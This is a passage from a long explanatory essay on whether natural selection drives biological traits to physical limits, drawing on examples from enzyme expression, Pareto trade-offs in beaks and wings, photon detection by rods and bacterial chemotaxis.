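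Savings of this kind would favour fast versions of abundant enzymes, many of which belong to central metabolism. They cannot be enough to bring an enzyme to the diffusion limit, because most central enzymes remain far below it, and Rubisco is slow despite being abundant and vital. Triosephosphate isomerase may have reached the limit partly because its reaction is chemically easy. It is also well known because it is fast, so it is weak evidence of how often strong selection produces a nearly perfect enzyme.

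### A protein level that evolved to its predicted optimum

Dekel and Alon (2005), in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, tested the effect of strong selection by measuring how fitness depends on a trait and predicting the trait's best value before letting bacteria evolve.

The trait was the amount of protein that *E. coli* makes from its lactose genes, which include those for β-galactosidase and the permease. To measure how much making the protein slows growth, Dekel and Alon used a chemical that switches the genes on but provides no food. Making the normal full amount slowed growth by about 4.5 per cent. To measure the benefit, they kept the genes fully on and varied the lactose. The growth benefit rose with the lactose concentration and levelled off at about 17 per cent.

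Let Z be the amount of protein relative to the normal full amount, and L the lactose concentration in millimoles per litre. The measurements fit the formula

change in growth = 0.17 × Z × L/(L + 0.4) − 0.02 × Z/(1 − Z/1.8).

The first term is the benefit, which grows in proportion to the protein. The second is the cost, which grows faster than the protein because each extra molecule takes resources from a cell that has less to spare. The best amount is the one at which a little more protein would add as much cost as benefit. Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

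Z = 1.8 × (1 − √(0.118 × (L + 0.4)/L)).

The normal full amount is best when the concentration, L, is about 0.6. The best amount is about 16 per cent higher when L is 5, and zero when L is below about 0.05.

Dekel and Alon then grew populations at several lactose concentrations, repeatedly transferring a small sample to fresh medium. Within a few hundred generations, the bacteria evolved protein levels close to the predicted optima. The formula also accounts for how quickly they evolved. Without lactose, a mutant that makes none of the protein grows 4.5 per cent faster than its ancestor. Starting from one cell in a million, the mutant would make up half the population after about 440 generations.

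Selection was so direct because the experiment removed most of the steps between the trait and reproduction. Bacteria that grew faster left more descendants in the next sample, so growth rate was almost the same as fitness. The food supply stayed constant, whereas a wild bacterium might meet lactose only occasionally. The chemical switch kept the genes on, so cells could not avoid the burden of expressing them by turning them off when they were useless. Mutations that change the amount of a protein are also fairly common, and the populations were large enough to contain many of them.

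Even here, selection was strong only at some distance from the optimum. According to the formula, a strain with 10 per cent too much or too little protein at a lactose concentration of 0.6 grows only about 0.13 per cent more slowly than the best strain. This difference has little effect over a few hundred generations, so the experiment could not have shown whether evolution would tune the amount more finely. A large natural population could respond to much smaller differences over longer periods if its environment stayed constant enough for the optimum not to move.

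The optimum was also specific to the proteins that the bacteria already had. It balanced the burden of making them against their benefit. *Evolutionary pressures on microbial metabolic strategies in the chemostat* (Wortel, Bosdriesz and colleagues, 2016) derives this trade-off more generally for enzymes in growing cells. A bacterium can therefore make almost exactly the right amount of an enzyme that is far from its physical limit.

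## One task or many: trade-offs between functions

The bacteria in Dekel and Alon's experiment had to balance only one benefit against one drawback. Many traits involve a harder compromise because one structure does several jobs. A finch may use the same beak to crack seeds and catch insects, and changes that improve it for one job can make it worse for the other. This is why the second condition is that a trait serves one well-defined task.

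### Two meanings of a measurable objective

"One well-defined task" can mean that biologists can state the task, calculate the best possible performance and measure how near the trait comes to it. It can also mean that success at the task affects reproduction consistently enough across generations for selection to act on it. Only consistent selection can bring a trait to its limit, but biologists' ability to calculate that limit affects which optima they notice.

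Strong selection on a trait and a calculable limit to its performance don't always occur together. Biochemists can compare an enzyme's speed with the limit set by diffusion, but most enzymes fall far short of it. Selection presumably acts strongly on the immune system's ability to distinguish germs from the body's own cells, but nobody can calculate the best possible performance. Most neurons present the same difficulty. According to *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy*, their tasks are still not fully understood, and their performance might be impossible to estimate even if they were.

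This biases the evidence for the second condition. A trait can be listed as near its physical limit only if somebody has calculated that limit, and the calculation is easiest when the trait has one obvious task. Single-task traits would dominate the list even if they were no closer to their limits than other traits. A fairer test compares traits that are all measurable but differ in how many of their tasks affect reproduction. For the same reason, the lack of a formula for the best possible learner isn't evidence of how consistently selection has acted on learning, or of whether learning is a single trait.

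The direction of selection needs to be consistent because selection in opposite directions cancels out. Suppose a thicker beak raises fitness by 1 per cent in generations when large seeds are plentiful and lowers it by 1 per cent in all others. If large seeds are plentiful in 60 per cent of generations, the average advantage is 0.6 × 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent, which is a fifth of the advantage in a good generation. If they are plentiful in 50 per cent, the average advantage is zero, even though selection is strong in every generation.

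### The Pareto front

A simple model shows what happens when two tasks matter all the time. Imagine a bird that uses one beak for seeds and insects. Let x be the beak's thickness, from 0 for the ideal insect-catching beak to 1 for the ideal seed-cracking beak, and let performance at each task fall with the square of the distance from the ideal:

seeds = 100 × (1 − (1 − x)²)

insects = 100 × (1 − x²).

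| Thickness (x) | Seeds | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 44 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 94 | 44 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

All five beaks are on the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot be improved at one task without getting worse at another. A crooked beak that scored 70 on both tasks would not be on the front, because a straight beak of medium thickness scores higher on both. Selection can remove the crookedness whatever the bird eats, but it cannot raise both scores to 100 because no such beak is possible.

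A species' best position on the front depends on how much each task contributes to reproduction. If a share w of fitness comes from seeds and the rest from insects, fitness is w × seeds + (1 − w) × insects. Setting the derivative with respect to beak thickness x to zero gives x = w. When the two foods matter equally, the best beak has a thickness of 0.5 and scores 75 on each. Selection cannot improve this beak further, even though an engineer who tested it on either food alone would find that a third more performance was possible.

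In this model, adding more tasks lowers the scores further. If n tasks matter equally and their ideal designs are all equally far apart, the best compromise scores 50 × (1 + 1/n) on each, which is 75 for two tasks, 67 for three and 62.5 for four, and never falls below 50. A trade-off this mild could not explain why the average enzyme is a thousand times or more below the diffusion limit. That would require a much sharper trade-off, in which a small move towards one ideal ruins performance at the other task.

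### Lines and triangles

Biologists often do not know which tasks matter, but trade-offs should leave a pattern in the traits of different species. In 2012, Shoval and colleagues worked out this pattern by assuming that each task has a single best design, called an archetype, and that performance falls with distance from it. Each species is a point in a space with one dimension for every measured trait. If two tasks matter, a species off the straight line between the two archetypes could get better at both tasks by moving to the nearest point on the line, which is closer to both archetypes. Selection should therefore bring species onto the line. By the same argument, if three tasks matter, species should lie within a triangle, however many traits biologists measure.

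One of their data sets consisted of five beak and body measurements from Darwin's ground finches in the Galápagos. Two dimensions captured 99 per cent of the variation, and within them the birds filled a triangle. Three species were near the corners: the cactus finch, whose long beak probes for insects and nectar; the large ground finch, which crushes large hard seeds; and the small ground finch, which eats small soft ones. Fewer than one in 10,000 randomly shuffled data sets fitted a triangle as closely.

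The shuffling treats species as independent data points. Edelaar (2013) objected to this in *Comment on "evolutionary trade-offs, pareto optimality, and the geometry of phenotype space"*, and species probably are not independent. Closely related species resemble each other because they inherited the same traits, so a few ancient differences can shape a whole cloud of points. Sun and Zhang tested how much this matters in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*. They simulated 100 traits that changed at random, without selection, along the family tree of 100 imaginary species. The standard software for finding Pareto fronts reported a statistically significant front in 75 of 100 such data sets, but in none when the species were all equally related.

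The laboratory that developed the software responded with a stricter test. In *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference*, Adler, Tendler and colleagues shuffled traits only among the closest relatives, which leaves most of the family resemblance in place. The triangular patterns in the shell traits of ammonites, extinct relatives of squid, and in the body mass and lifespan of mammals remained significant (P = 0.012 and 0.024). The ammonites' history is more persuasive than these P values. One mass extinction left only five genera alive and another left only two, and both times the survivors' descendants filled the same triangle again. The paper concentrates on ammonites, mammals and cancers, so it does little to settle the case of the finches.

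Even a genuine triangle does not show how far species are from a physical limit, because the software finds the corners by fitting a shape around the observed species. A corner is roughly the most specialised design that evolution has produced, and physics might allow a much better one.

### More tasks, more peaks

Calculating the performance of designs that never existed avoids this problem. The botanist Karl Niklas did this for the earliest land plants with water-conducting tissue, which had forking stems and no leaves or roots. In *Morphological Evolution Through Complex Domains of Fitness* (1995), he generated 200,000 branching shapes by varying six quantities, three for each side of a fork (two angles and the probability of further branching). He then used physical formulas to score each shape on catching light, standing up without breaking and spreading spores. The score for spreading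 spores rose with the number and height of the branch tips.

For each combination of tasks, Niklas ran a computer search for peaks, which are designs fitter than all similar designs. The search started from a Y-shaped plant like the oldest known fossils and moved to fitter and fitter shapes until it had found every peak.

| Tasks that determine fitness | Peaks |
|---|---|
| Light | 3 |
| Stability | 3 |
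| Spores | 1 |
| Stability and spores | 1 |
| Light and spores | 5 |
| Light and stability | 5 |
| All three | 7 |

Landscapes had more peaks on average when fitness depended on several tasks, but with only seven landscapes the difference was not statistically significant. Conflict between the tasks seems to matter more than their number. Upright branches are good for both stability and spores, so combining these two tasks produced no new peak. Spread-out branches catch more light but bend more under their own weight, and combining light with stability raised the number of peaks from three to five.

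The peaks also became flatter. Relative to the ancestral plant, the fitness of the best designs was about ten times higher on single-task landscapes than on those with several tasks. Some of this flattening comes from Niklas's formula for overall fitness, √(light × spores) divided by the bending load. If a plant catches a hundred times as much light and nothing else changes, it is a hundred times fitter when only light counts but ten times fitter by the combined formula.

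Later versions gave similar results. *Adaptive walks through fitness landscapes for early vascular land plants* (Niklas, 1997) added the task of keeping surface area small to conserve water, and *Evolutionary walks through a land plant morphospace* (Niklas, 1999) used about a billion designs. In both, the peaks became more numerous and less prominent as tasks were added. But Niklas acknowledged in 1999 that these results follow from how the model arranges the designs and defines fitness. The simulations illustrate what trade-offs can do, but they are weak evidence of what happened to real plants.

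If real landscapes flatten in this way, having many tasks also undermines the first condition. On a flatter peak, the same change in design brings a smaller gain in fitness, so drift overwhelms selection sooner. Which peak a lineage reaches also depends more on where it started.

### How good are birds' wings?

Walters and colleagues made a similar comparison with living animals. Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, traced the outlines of outstretched wings from 1,139 species, covering 36 of the 41 orders of living birds. They then created a grid of 506 artificial wing outlines, extending 20 per cent beyond the range of real ones. After discarding 75 outlines that crossed themselves, they calculated four measures for the rest:

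- **Aspect ratio** is the square of the wing's length divided by its area. Long, narrow wings reduce the energy needed to travel a given distance.
- **Second moment of area** is larger when more of the wing's area lies towards the tip. It serves as a proxy for the ability to make tight turns.
- **Pitch agility** describes how easily the wing becomes unstable as it tilts, which helps a bird to change direction suddenly.
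- **Tip angle** describes how pointed the wing is. Pointed tips reduce drag, and broad tips provide more lift for a fast take-off.

Earlier research on flight suggested which measures should matter for which birds. Where several mattered, Walters and colleagues ranked the artificial shapes by Pareto fronts. The first front contained the shapes that no other shape beat on every measure. They then removed those shapes to find the second front, and repeated the process for the rest. A shape's combined score is the number of fronts between it and the worst front, divided by the sum of that number and the number of fronts between it and the best. A shape two fronts from the best and eight from the worst therefore scores 8/(2 + 8) = 0.8.

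| Birds | Measures | Average score (best = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Albatrosses and other marine soarers | Aspect ratio | 0.65 |
| Albatrosses and other marine soarers | Second moment of area, tip angle | 0.60 |
| Birds that hunt insects in flight | Second moment of area, pitch agility, tip angle | 0.90 |
| Hovering birds | Pitch agility | about 0.85 |
| Hovering birds | Second moment of area, pitch agility | 0.94–0.97 |

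No living bird came near the best aspect ratio, and the closest were only about halfway up the slope towards it. Many species, mainly perching birds, fell short on every measure and combination of measures. Birds with demanding ways of moving, including hummingbirds and penguins, had the most nearly optimal wings. In Nautilus' *Most Bird Wings Aren’t Optimized for Flight* (2026), Walters concluded that for many birds "good enough is good enough" in flight. That is one possible reading, but low scores could also mean that wings are excellent at tasks that nobody scored.

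The scores do not measure how efficiently birds fly, so a score of 0.65 does not mean that an albatross wastes 35 per cent of its energy. The thinnest shapes in the grid have the highest aspect ratios, so extending the grid would probably have added a thinner "best" wing and lowered the albatross's score. The analysis also ignores body size and considers only fully spread wings. It probably underrates condors and other birds that soar on rising air, because the wing outline barely captures how their separated wingtip feathers reduce drag.

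A high score is also easier to reach when it combines several measures. A shape can lie on a Pareto front by doing very well on one measure and poorly on the others, so each extra measure adds another way to reach the front. The aerial hunters' 0.90 on three measures is therefore not directly comparable with the albatross's 0.65 on one.

The albatrosses' shortfall is still hard to explain by trade-offs. If they gave up a high aspect ratio to turn well and reduce drag, they should score close to 1 when the analysis includes turning and drag, but they score 0.60. Walters and colleagues suggest that taking off and landing limit wing length, since albatrosses must land to breed and very long wings make this harder without wind. The explanation is plausible, but it adds a new task after the planned ones failed to account for the data, and a biologist could explain almost any trait's shortfall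 this way. Testing it would require adding a measure of take-off to the analysis and checking whether albatrosses then move close to the front.

### When selection on one trait moves another

Two traits can also interfere with each other because they share genes, so mutations that improve one tend to change the other. A design that is ideal in both respects may still be physically possible, unlike in the beak model, where no single beak could be ideal for both foods.

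Selection and the response to it are therefore separate things. As Svensson (2023) explains, the response is the genetic change from one generation to the next, and it depends on the available genetic variation. Russell Lande, who adapted statistical tools from plant and animal breeding, expressed the relationship as

response = G × β.

The selection gradient, β, describes how strongly each trait affects relative fitness when the other traits stay the same. The genetic covariance matrix, G, describes how much inherited variation each trait has and how much each pair of traits varies together.

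For example, suppose that wing length and leg length each have a genetic variance of 0.5, in units where the total variance of each trait is 1, and that their covariance is 0.4. The responses per generation are

change in wings = 0.5 × β(wings) + 0.4 × β(legs)

change in legs = 0.4 × β(wings) + 0.5 × β(legs).

If selection favours longer wings with a gradient of 0.2 and does not act on legs, wings grow by 0.10 standard deviations per generation and legs grow by 0.08. If selection also favours shorter legs, with a gradient of −0.3, this stronger selection on legs reduces wing length by 0.12. The total change in wings is then 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02, so wings get shorter even though selection favours longer ones.

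This effect is usually temporary. As the legs approach their best length, selection on them weakens, and the wings begin to respond to their own selection. In the example, the population has nine times as much genetic variation for lengthening wings and legs together as for lengthening one and shortening the other (0.5 + 0.4 against 0.5 − 0.4). Evolution in the second direction is therefore slow but possible. It would be impossible only if the genetic correlation were perfect (a covariance of 0.5) and no new kind of mutation appeared.

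Breeding experiments show that even closely linked traits can separate. In 2002, Beldade, Koops and Brakefield reported that they had bred butterflies for the sizes of two eyespots on the same wing. The two spots share a developmental pathway and normally vary together, but the experiment produced butterflies in which either spot was large and the other small. Shared genes therefore better explain why a trait is far from its optimum during rapid change than why it has stayed far from it for millions of years. However, a trait may never catch up if the environment keeps moving the optimum.

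### The cost of complexity

The geneticist Ronald Fisher gave a more general argument in 1930 that organisms with many traits are harder to improve. He pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension per trait, at some distance z from the best combination. A mutation moves the point a distance r in a random direction. If the angle between this direction and the direction of the optimum is θ, the new distance squared is

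z² + r² − 2zr × cos θ.

The mutation is beneficial if this squared distance is smaller than z², which requires cos θ > r/(2z). A very small mutation therefore has almost an even chance of being beneficial, however many traits there are. A larger one has to point more directly at the target, which becomes less likely as traits are added, because almost all random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles to the direction of the target. For n traits, cos θ averages zero and typically varies by about 1/√n.

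A mutation that moves the organism by a fifth of its distance from the optimum is beneficial only if cos θ exceeds 0.1. The chance of this is about 31 per cent with 25 traits, 16 per cent with 100 and 2 per cent with 400.

H. Allen Orr showed in 2000 that having more traits slows adaptation more than Fisher's calculation suggests. With more traits, fewer mutations are beneficial, and the beneficial ones bring smaller gains on average, which makes them more likely to disappear by chance. Orr combined these effects and found that, for mutations of a given size, the rate of adaptation falls at least in inverse proportion to the number of traits, so an organism with twice as many traits would adapt at most half as fast.

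A population that approaches the optimum more slowly can still end up just as close to it. Lynch's balance between selection and drift, described in the previous section, gives a rough estimate of the final distance. Suppose that mutation has no preferred direction and that fitness falls off around the optimum as a bell-shaped curve. Each independent trait then lowers fitness by an average of 1/(4Ne), where Ne is the effective population size. With 100 traits and an Ne of 10,000, the total loss is 100/40,000, or 0.25 per cent. Biased mutation would increase this loss, but complexity alone does not seem to keep fitness far below its maximum. A trait with a very low fitness elasticity could still fall well short in physical performance.

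Fisher's and Orr's models also assume that every mutation can affect every trait. In 2008, Wagner and colleagues located regions of the mouse genome that influence 70 measurements of the skeleton, and found that most regions affected only a few measurements. Similarly, Wang, Liao and Zhang found in 2010 that disabling a gene in yeast, roundworms or mice usually changed a small fraction of the recorded traits. If a typical mutation affects five traits out of 500, its chance of being beneficial depends almost entirely on those five.

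These studies probably underestimate how widely mutations act, because they count only effects large enough to detect. Much larger human studies find more overlap. Watanabe and colleagues reported in 2019 that 90 per cent of the genome regions associated with any trait overlapped with regions associated with other traits. But this figure overstates how widely single mutations act, because a region can contain several variants with separate effects, and many of the traits, such as weight and waist size, are related. The evidence suggests that most mutations have noticeable effects on few traits and perhaps slight effects on many more. Complexity would then still have a cost, but a much smaller one than the original models imply.

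### Several tasks, and still close to the best

Hummingbirds are a test of the second condition because they depend on their wings to hover at flowers, fly forwards between them and chase rivals. Under the condition as stated, their wings should be mediocre at each task, yet hovering birds score about 0.85 on pitch agility alone. *Hummingbird and Hawkmoth Wing Shape* describes two groups of hovering moths that evolved wings of a similar shape, which suggests that hovering favours this shape in very different animals.

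The beak model shows how a trait with more than one task can stay near its limit. If seeds provide 90 per cent of fitness and insects provide 10 per cent, the best thickness is 0.9, and the beak scores 99 on seeds and 19 on insects, so the minor task hardly reduces performance at the dominant one. Tasks that favour the same design, such as stability and spore dispersal in Niklas's plants, also cause little loss. Requiring a single task is therefore too strict, because a trait can have many tasks and stay near its limit if one matters far more than the rest or if they do not conflict.

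Diving birds show what happens when two important tasks do conflict. Penguins swim with their wings and have lost the ability to fly. On measures of agile movement, their wings average 0.84, and some exceed 0.97, although Walters and colleagues took these measures from earlier research on flight in air. Thick-billed murres use their wings both to fly and to swim under water. Elliott and colleagues reported in 2013 that murres use more energy in flight, relative to their resting rate, than almost any other animal yet measured. They use much less energy when diving, but still more than penguins do. The compromise makes murres less efficient both in air and under water, as expected from the Pareto front.

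Organisms can also avoid a compromise by giving each task its own structure. The human eye must work in both starlight and bright sunshine, which differ in intensity by a factor of many millions. No single type of receptor cell covers the whole range well. Rods respond to single photons but stop being useful in daylight, whereas cones need more light and respond faster. Because cones provide daytime vision, selection could make rods extremely sensitive without leaving the animal blind in daylight.

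## Limits set by noise and limits set by materials

A rod that responds to one photon cannot detect less light, because light does not come in smaller amounts. The third proposed condition, generalised from such cases, is that selection brings traits closer to limits set by noise than to limits set by an organism's materials.

### Why a noise limit might be easier to reach

Noise limits exist because many signals arrive as separate random events, such as photons reaching an insect's eye. An estimate based on N events has a relative error of about 1/√N. An animal can reduce this error by collecting light for longer or by pooling signals from more receptors.

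Both improvements can come in small steps. Going from 100 receptors to 101 cuts the error by about 0.5 per cent, and the extra receptor is a copy of something the animal already makes. Returns diminish, since halving the error takes four times as many receptors. Pooling reduces only independent errors, so it cannot remove noise that all the receptors share.

The organism's own machinery adds further noise. If this internal noise causes a relative error σ that is independent of the signal, the squared errors add up to 1/N + σ². Define precision as one divided by the squared error. The organism then achieves this share of the precision that the signal allows:

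(1/N) / (1/N + σ²) = 1/(1 + Nσ²).

The table gives the result for an internal error of 1 per cent.

| Events (N) | Error from the signal | Total error | Share of available precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10.05% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.4% | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1.005% | 1% |

With 100 events, perfecting the internal machinery would reduce the total error by only half a per cent of its value. With a million events, the same imperfect machinery loses 99 per cent of the available precision. A noise limit should therefore be easiest to reach when events are few and each produces a large response.

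There is no such gradual route past the limits set by materials. Adding bone tissue lets a bone carry more weight by making it thicker, but doesn't make the tissue itself stronger. To match the strength of carbon fibre, an animal would need a different substance and the means to make it. Biological materials can perform far worse than engineered ones. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, while signals in a copper cable travel at more than half the speed of light, over a million times as fast.

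### Counting photons

In 1942, Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne measured how little light people can see. Subjects whose eyes had adapted to the dark reported whether they saw flashes lasting a thousandth of a second. They saw 60 per cent of flashes when 54 to 148 photons reached the front of the eye. The eye reflects or absorbs many photons before they reach the retina, and others pass through the retina without effect, so Hecht and colleagues estimated that only 5 to 14 produced a signal.

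Those photons fell on an area containing about 500 rods. If seven photons land at random among them, the chance that any two hit the same rod is only about 4 per cent, so individual rods must respond to single photons.

A second estimate came from how steeply the chance of seeing a flash rises with brightness, which does not depend on how many photons the eye loses. Identical flashes deliver varying numbers of photons, so someone who needs only one photon will see some very dim flashes and miss some brighter ones. Their chance of seeing a flash therefore rises slowly with brightness. The chance rises more steeply for someone who needs many photons. The measured curves fitted a requirement of about five to seven photons. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* gives later estimates ranging from a few to several tens, and notes that behavioural data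 do not constrain the underlying models well.

In 1979, Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau recorded the responses of single toad rods by drawing them into fine glass pipettes and measuring the electrical current. A dim flash produced either no response, a response of a standard size, or one about twice as large, as expected if the rod had absorbed zero, one or two photons.

Rods also respond occasionally in complete darkness. Heat can make a molecule of their pigment, rhodopsin, change shape just as a photon would, and the resulting signal looks the same. Baylor and other colleagues later found that this happens about once every 160 seconds in a monkey rod. A rod contains roughly 100 million rhodopsin molecules, so heat triggers any given molecule about once every 500 years on average.

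These false alarms help explain why people need several photons to see a flash. The eye adds up light over about 0.3 seconds, according to *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*. In that time, 500 rods produce about one false event (500 × 0.3/160 ≈ 0.9). If one event were enough to see a flash, heat alone would make people see one in about 60 per cent of these intervals. Requiring five events reduces this to about 0.3 per cent. In 1988, Aho and colleagues found that frogs could detect dimmer light when their bodies were colder, which fits the idea that heat sets the threshold.

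Ordinary light sources emit a varying number of photons, so it remained uncertain whether people can see a single one. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, used a crystal that produces photons in pairs. A camera detected one photon of each pair, which confirmed that its partner was on its way to the subject's eye. Three trained men said which of two short intervals contained the photon. In 2,420 single-photon trials they were right 51.6 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

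A score this low is not surprising. Tinsley and colleagues estimated that only about 6 per cent of these trials produced a signal in the retina, because photons were lost in both the apparatus and the eye, so even a perfect observer of retinal signals would score about 53 per cent. However, the result fell just short of the usual standard of significance (P = 0.0545), and the subjects also scored 50.5 per cent on trials in which almost no photons reached them.

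The trials in which subjects felt most confident give better evidence. Subjects were right in 60 per cent of these, compared with 50.7 per cent of equally confident trials in which the camera had detected no photon. The experiment makes it likely that people can sometimes see one photon, but it needs repeating because it had only three subjects and the effect was small.

Bialek argues that the visual system could hardly do better given the dark noise of its rods, because the retina's circuits filter signals in a way that suits this noise. But the eye is about ten times below the limit when measured by the share of arriving photons it detects. In the 1942 experiment, only about one in ten of the photons that reached the front of the eye produced a signal. Superconducting detectors register more than 90 per cent of arriving photons, although they work only at temperatures near absolute zero.

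The rod is close to a limit set by dark noise, and this limit also involves both noise and materials. Dark noise is random, but its rate depends on the chemistry of rhodopsin, so a more stable pigment would lower it.

### A fly neuron that detects motion

Circuits of many cells can also come close to a noise limit. In experiments that Bialek describes, flies saw a pattern jump sideways, and the neuron H1 responded with a few extra impulses within about 40 milliseconds. A single response from H1 is usually enough to distinguish jumps that differ by 0.12 degrees, about a tenth of the angle between neighbouring receptors.

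The finer limit, for an ideal photon counter, is about 0.04 degrees. Each receptor catches about 10,000 photons per second, or 100 in ten milliseconds, so its reading of brightness is uncertain by 10 per cent. The contrast of the pattern, as seen through the fly's lenses, is also about 10 per cent. One receptor can therefore barely detect a shift as large as its own blur, which is about 1.2 degrees. H1 combines signals from about a thousand receptors, which reduces the error by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, from 1.2 degrees to about 0.04.

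By this rough calculation, H1 is about three times less precise than an ideal photon counter. It stays within a factor of two of the optimum achievable with real photoreceptors for about the first 30 milliseconds of its response. Bialek and his collaborators found the same factor of two in a different test, in which they reconstructed a continuously changing velocity from the neuron's impulses and compared the errors with the limits set by receptor noise and optical blur.

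Low photon counts help to explain this success. When a receptor's reading is based on only 100 photons, internal noise well below 10 per cent has little effect on its accuracy.

Noise may also explain how insects estimate motion. They appear to multiply signals from neighbouring receptors, a method that gives a fourfold higher speed when the contrast of the scene doubles. Dividing the change in brightness over time by the change across space would give the correct speed if there were no noise, but it greatly amplifies random errors. Multiplying can therefore be the best strategy when signals are noisy, even though contrast distorts its estimate of speed.

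To find out which method suits natural scenes, researchers walked through woodland carrying a camera that mimics the fly's eye, and recorded the camera's rotation. For most of the camera's input, the best possible estimate of speed was close to the one that multiplication gives. Bialek notes that detailed comparisons with the responses of real neurons have yet to be made.

### Chemical sensing in bacteria

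Bacteria were long the third standard example. In *Physics of Chemoreception* (1977), Berg and Purcell asked how accurately a cell could measure the concentration of a chemical around it. They first imagined a device that counts every molecule inside a sphere of radius a. At a concentration c, the sphere contains about a³c molecules, so a single count has a relative error of about 1/√(a³c).

A second count adds information only after diffusion has replaced the molecules, which takes a time of about a²/D, where D measures how fast they diffuse. In a time T, the device can make about TD/a² independent counts, and averaging them gives

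relative error ≈ 1/√(DacT).

A cell with a radius of one micrometre takes about a hundredth of a second to measure the concentration of a small molecule to within 1 per cent, if the molecule is present at one micromole per litre.

Real cells detect molecules with receptors on their surface. They need few of them, because a molecule that touches the cell usually bumps into it many more times before drifting away, and each bump is another chance to find a receptor. Berg and Purcell calculated that 3,100 receptors, covering less than a thousandth of the cell, could catch half as many molecules as a completely absorbing surface, so adding more could at most double the catch. A single receptor would need about 17 seconds to reach 1 per cent accuracy, while by their formulas 3,100 receptors need about a hundredth of a second.

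Berg and Purcell then compared *E. coli* with this limit. The bacterium swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It measures how the concentration changes as it swims and extends the runs that take it towards food. Berg and Purcell assumed that the change during a single run must stand out from the noise. For several published experiments, they calculated that even an ideal cell would need about 0.1 to 1.4 seconds to detect the change. Real runs were hardly longer, so they concluded that the bacterium's design was nearly optimal and that almost every captured molecule must contribute to the signal.

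This was the accepted view for nearly fifty years. *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (Bialek, 2024) still cites bacteria that count every arriving molecule, along with photon counting, as evidence that organisms approach physical limits.

Mattingly and colleagues found a flaw in the argument. Small biases add up over many runs, so a bacterium does not have to judge the direction correctly on every run. In their simulations, cells climbed a gradient in which the signal-to-noise ratio was about 36 times lower than Berg and Purcell's assumption requires. Finding food is therefore not evidence that bacteria count molecules well.

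To measure the shortfall, Mattingly and colleagues compared two quantities. One was the information that arriving molecules carry about whether the concentration is rising or falling. The other was the information about the same thing that survives in the activity of an enzyme inside the cell, which controls tumbling. They needed three kinds of measurement:

- They tracked swimming cells to find out how quickly the concentration around them would change in a given gradient.
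- They held cells still, repeatedly raised and lowered the concentration of the amino acid aspartate, and used fluorescent proteins to follow the enzyme's response.
- They kept the concentration constant for about 20 minutes and recorded how much the enzyme's activity fluctuated by itself.

In shallow gradients, the enzyme's activity carried at most about 1.4 per cent of the available information. The share rose to about 10 per cent in the steepest gradient considered, where the concentration changes by about 4 per cent every tenth of a millimetre. It rose because perfect counting has less of an advantage when the signal is that strong, not because the cells count molecules better.

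These percentages describe the typical cell, and the best cells may be about five times closer to the limit. The percentages are also upper estimates. The fluorescent proteins responded too slowly to reveal fast fluctuations, so Mattingly and colleagues assumed that the enzyme had only the minimum fast noise that the arrival of molecules must cause.

The chosen limit is also lenient, because it counts only molecules that reach the cluster of receptors, which has a radius of about 60 nanometres. By Berg and Purcell's formulas, an absorbing cell with a radius of 0.8 micrometres would catch about 40 times as many. If the limit were based on such a cell, *E. coli* would have only about a three-thousandth of the available information in a shallow gradient. Berg and Purcell had expected receptors to be spread widely over the cell's surface, which is the best arrangement for catching molecules.

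The bacterium may fall short of the limit partly because so many molecules arrive. At one micromole per litre, about 120,000 molecules reach the receptor cluster each second, and chance makes this number vary by only about 0.3 per cent, so internal noise would have to be even smaller to make no difference. This cannot be the full explanation, because the bacterium comes no closer to the limit when molecules are scarce. Below about one micromole per litre, the enzyme's response to each molecule no longer grows as the concentration falls, so fewer molecules produce a weaker signal against the same internal noise.

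### What the lost information costs

Mattingly and colleagues found that climbing speed varies with the square root of the information, so a large loss of information causes a smaller loss of speed. A cell with 10 per cent of the available information climbs about a third as fast as an ideal cell, and one with 1.4 per cent climbs about an eighth as fast.

The marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* seemed to do much better. In *Bacteria push the limits of chemotactic precision to navigate dynamic chemical gradients*, Brumley, Carrara and colleagues (2019) used flashes of light to release small pulses of the amino acid glutamate, and recorded more than a million swimming paths. They also simulated bacteria with different amounts of sensory noise. The simulated cells behaved most like the real ones when their errors were 6.6 times the theoretical minimum. Other versions of the model gave factors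 between 4.2 and 8.4.

This result depends on how long the cells average their measurements. Brumley and colleagues assumed a tenth of a second, because the cell's chemistry cannot respond much faster and its shortest runs last only slightly longer. Mattingly and colleagues reply that the signal persists for about 0.45 seconds and that an ideal cell would use all of that time. Squared error falls with the cube of the averaging time, so the true limit on squared error is about 90 times lower.

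The difference between the two bacteria is also smaller than it appears from the published numbers. The factor of 6.6 is a ratio of errors, but the information in a weak signal depends on the squared error, so an error 6.6 times the minimum corresponds to about 1/44, or 2 per cent, of the available information. This is close to the figure for *E. coli*, even before correcting for averaging time.

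*Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) suggests that bacteria may not need the information they lose. It cites Berg and Purcell's finding that a cell needs few receptors, and later work suggesting that bacteria use a general strategy that secures a reasonable food supply in almost any environment. Random variation in run length might even help them explore when food is patchy.

The first of these points does not explain the loss, which happens after the receptors have caught the molecules. The other two are more relevant, because an ideal gradient climber might not be the fittest bacterium. Endres also points out that the new work relies mainly on information theory, and calls for simulations with more biochemical detail.

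Mattingly and colleagues offer several other explanations. *E. coli* has to sense many chemicals over a wide range of concentrations, and receptors for one chemical weaken the response to the others. It may also need to amplify its signals enough to overcome noise in the motors that turn its flagella, and the densely packed receptors that provide this amplification probably also add noise. *Bacterial sensors poised at criticality* (2026) describes a related compromise in the receptor arrays between strong amplification and a fast response.

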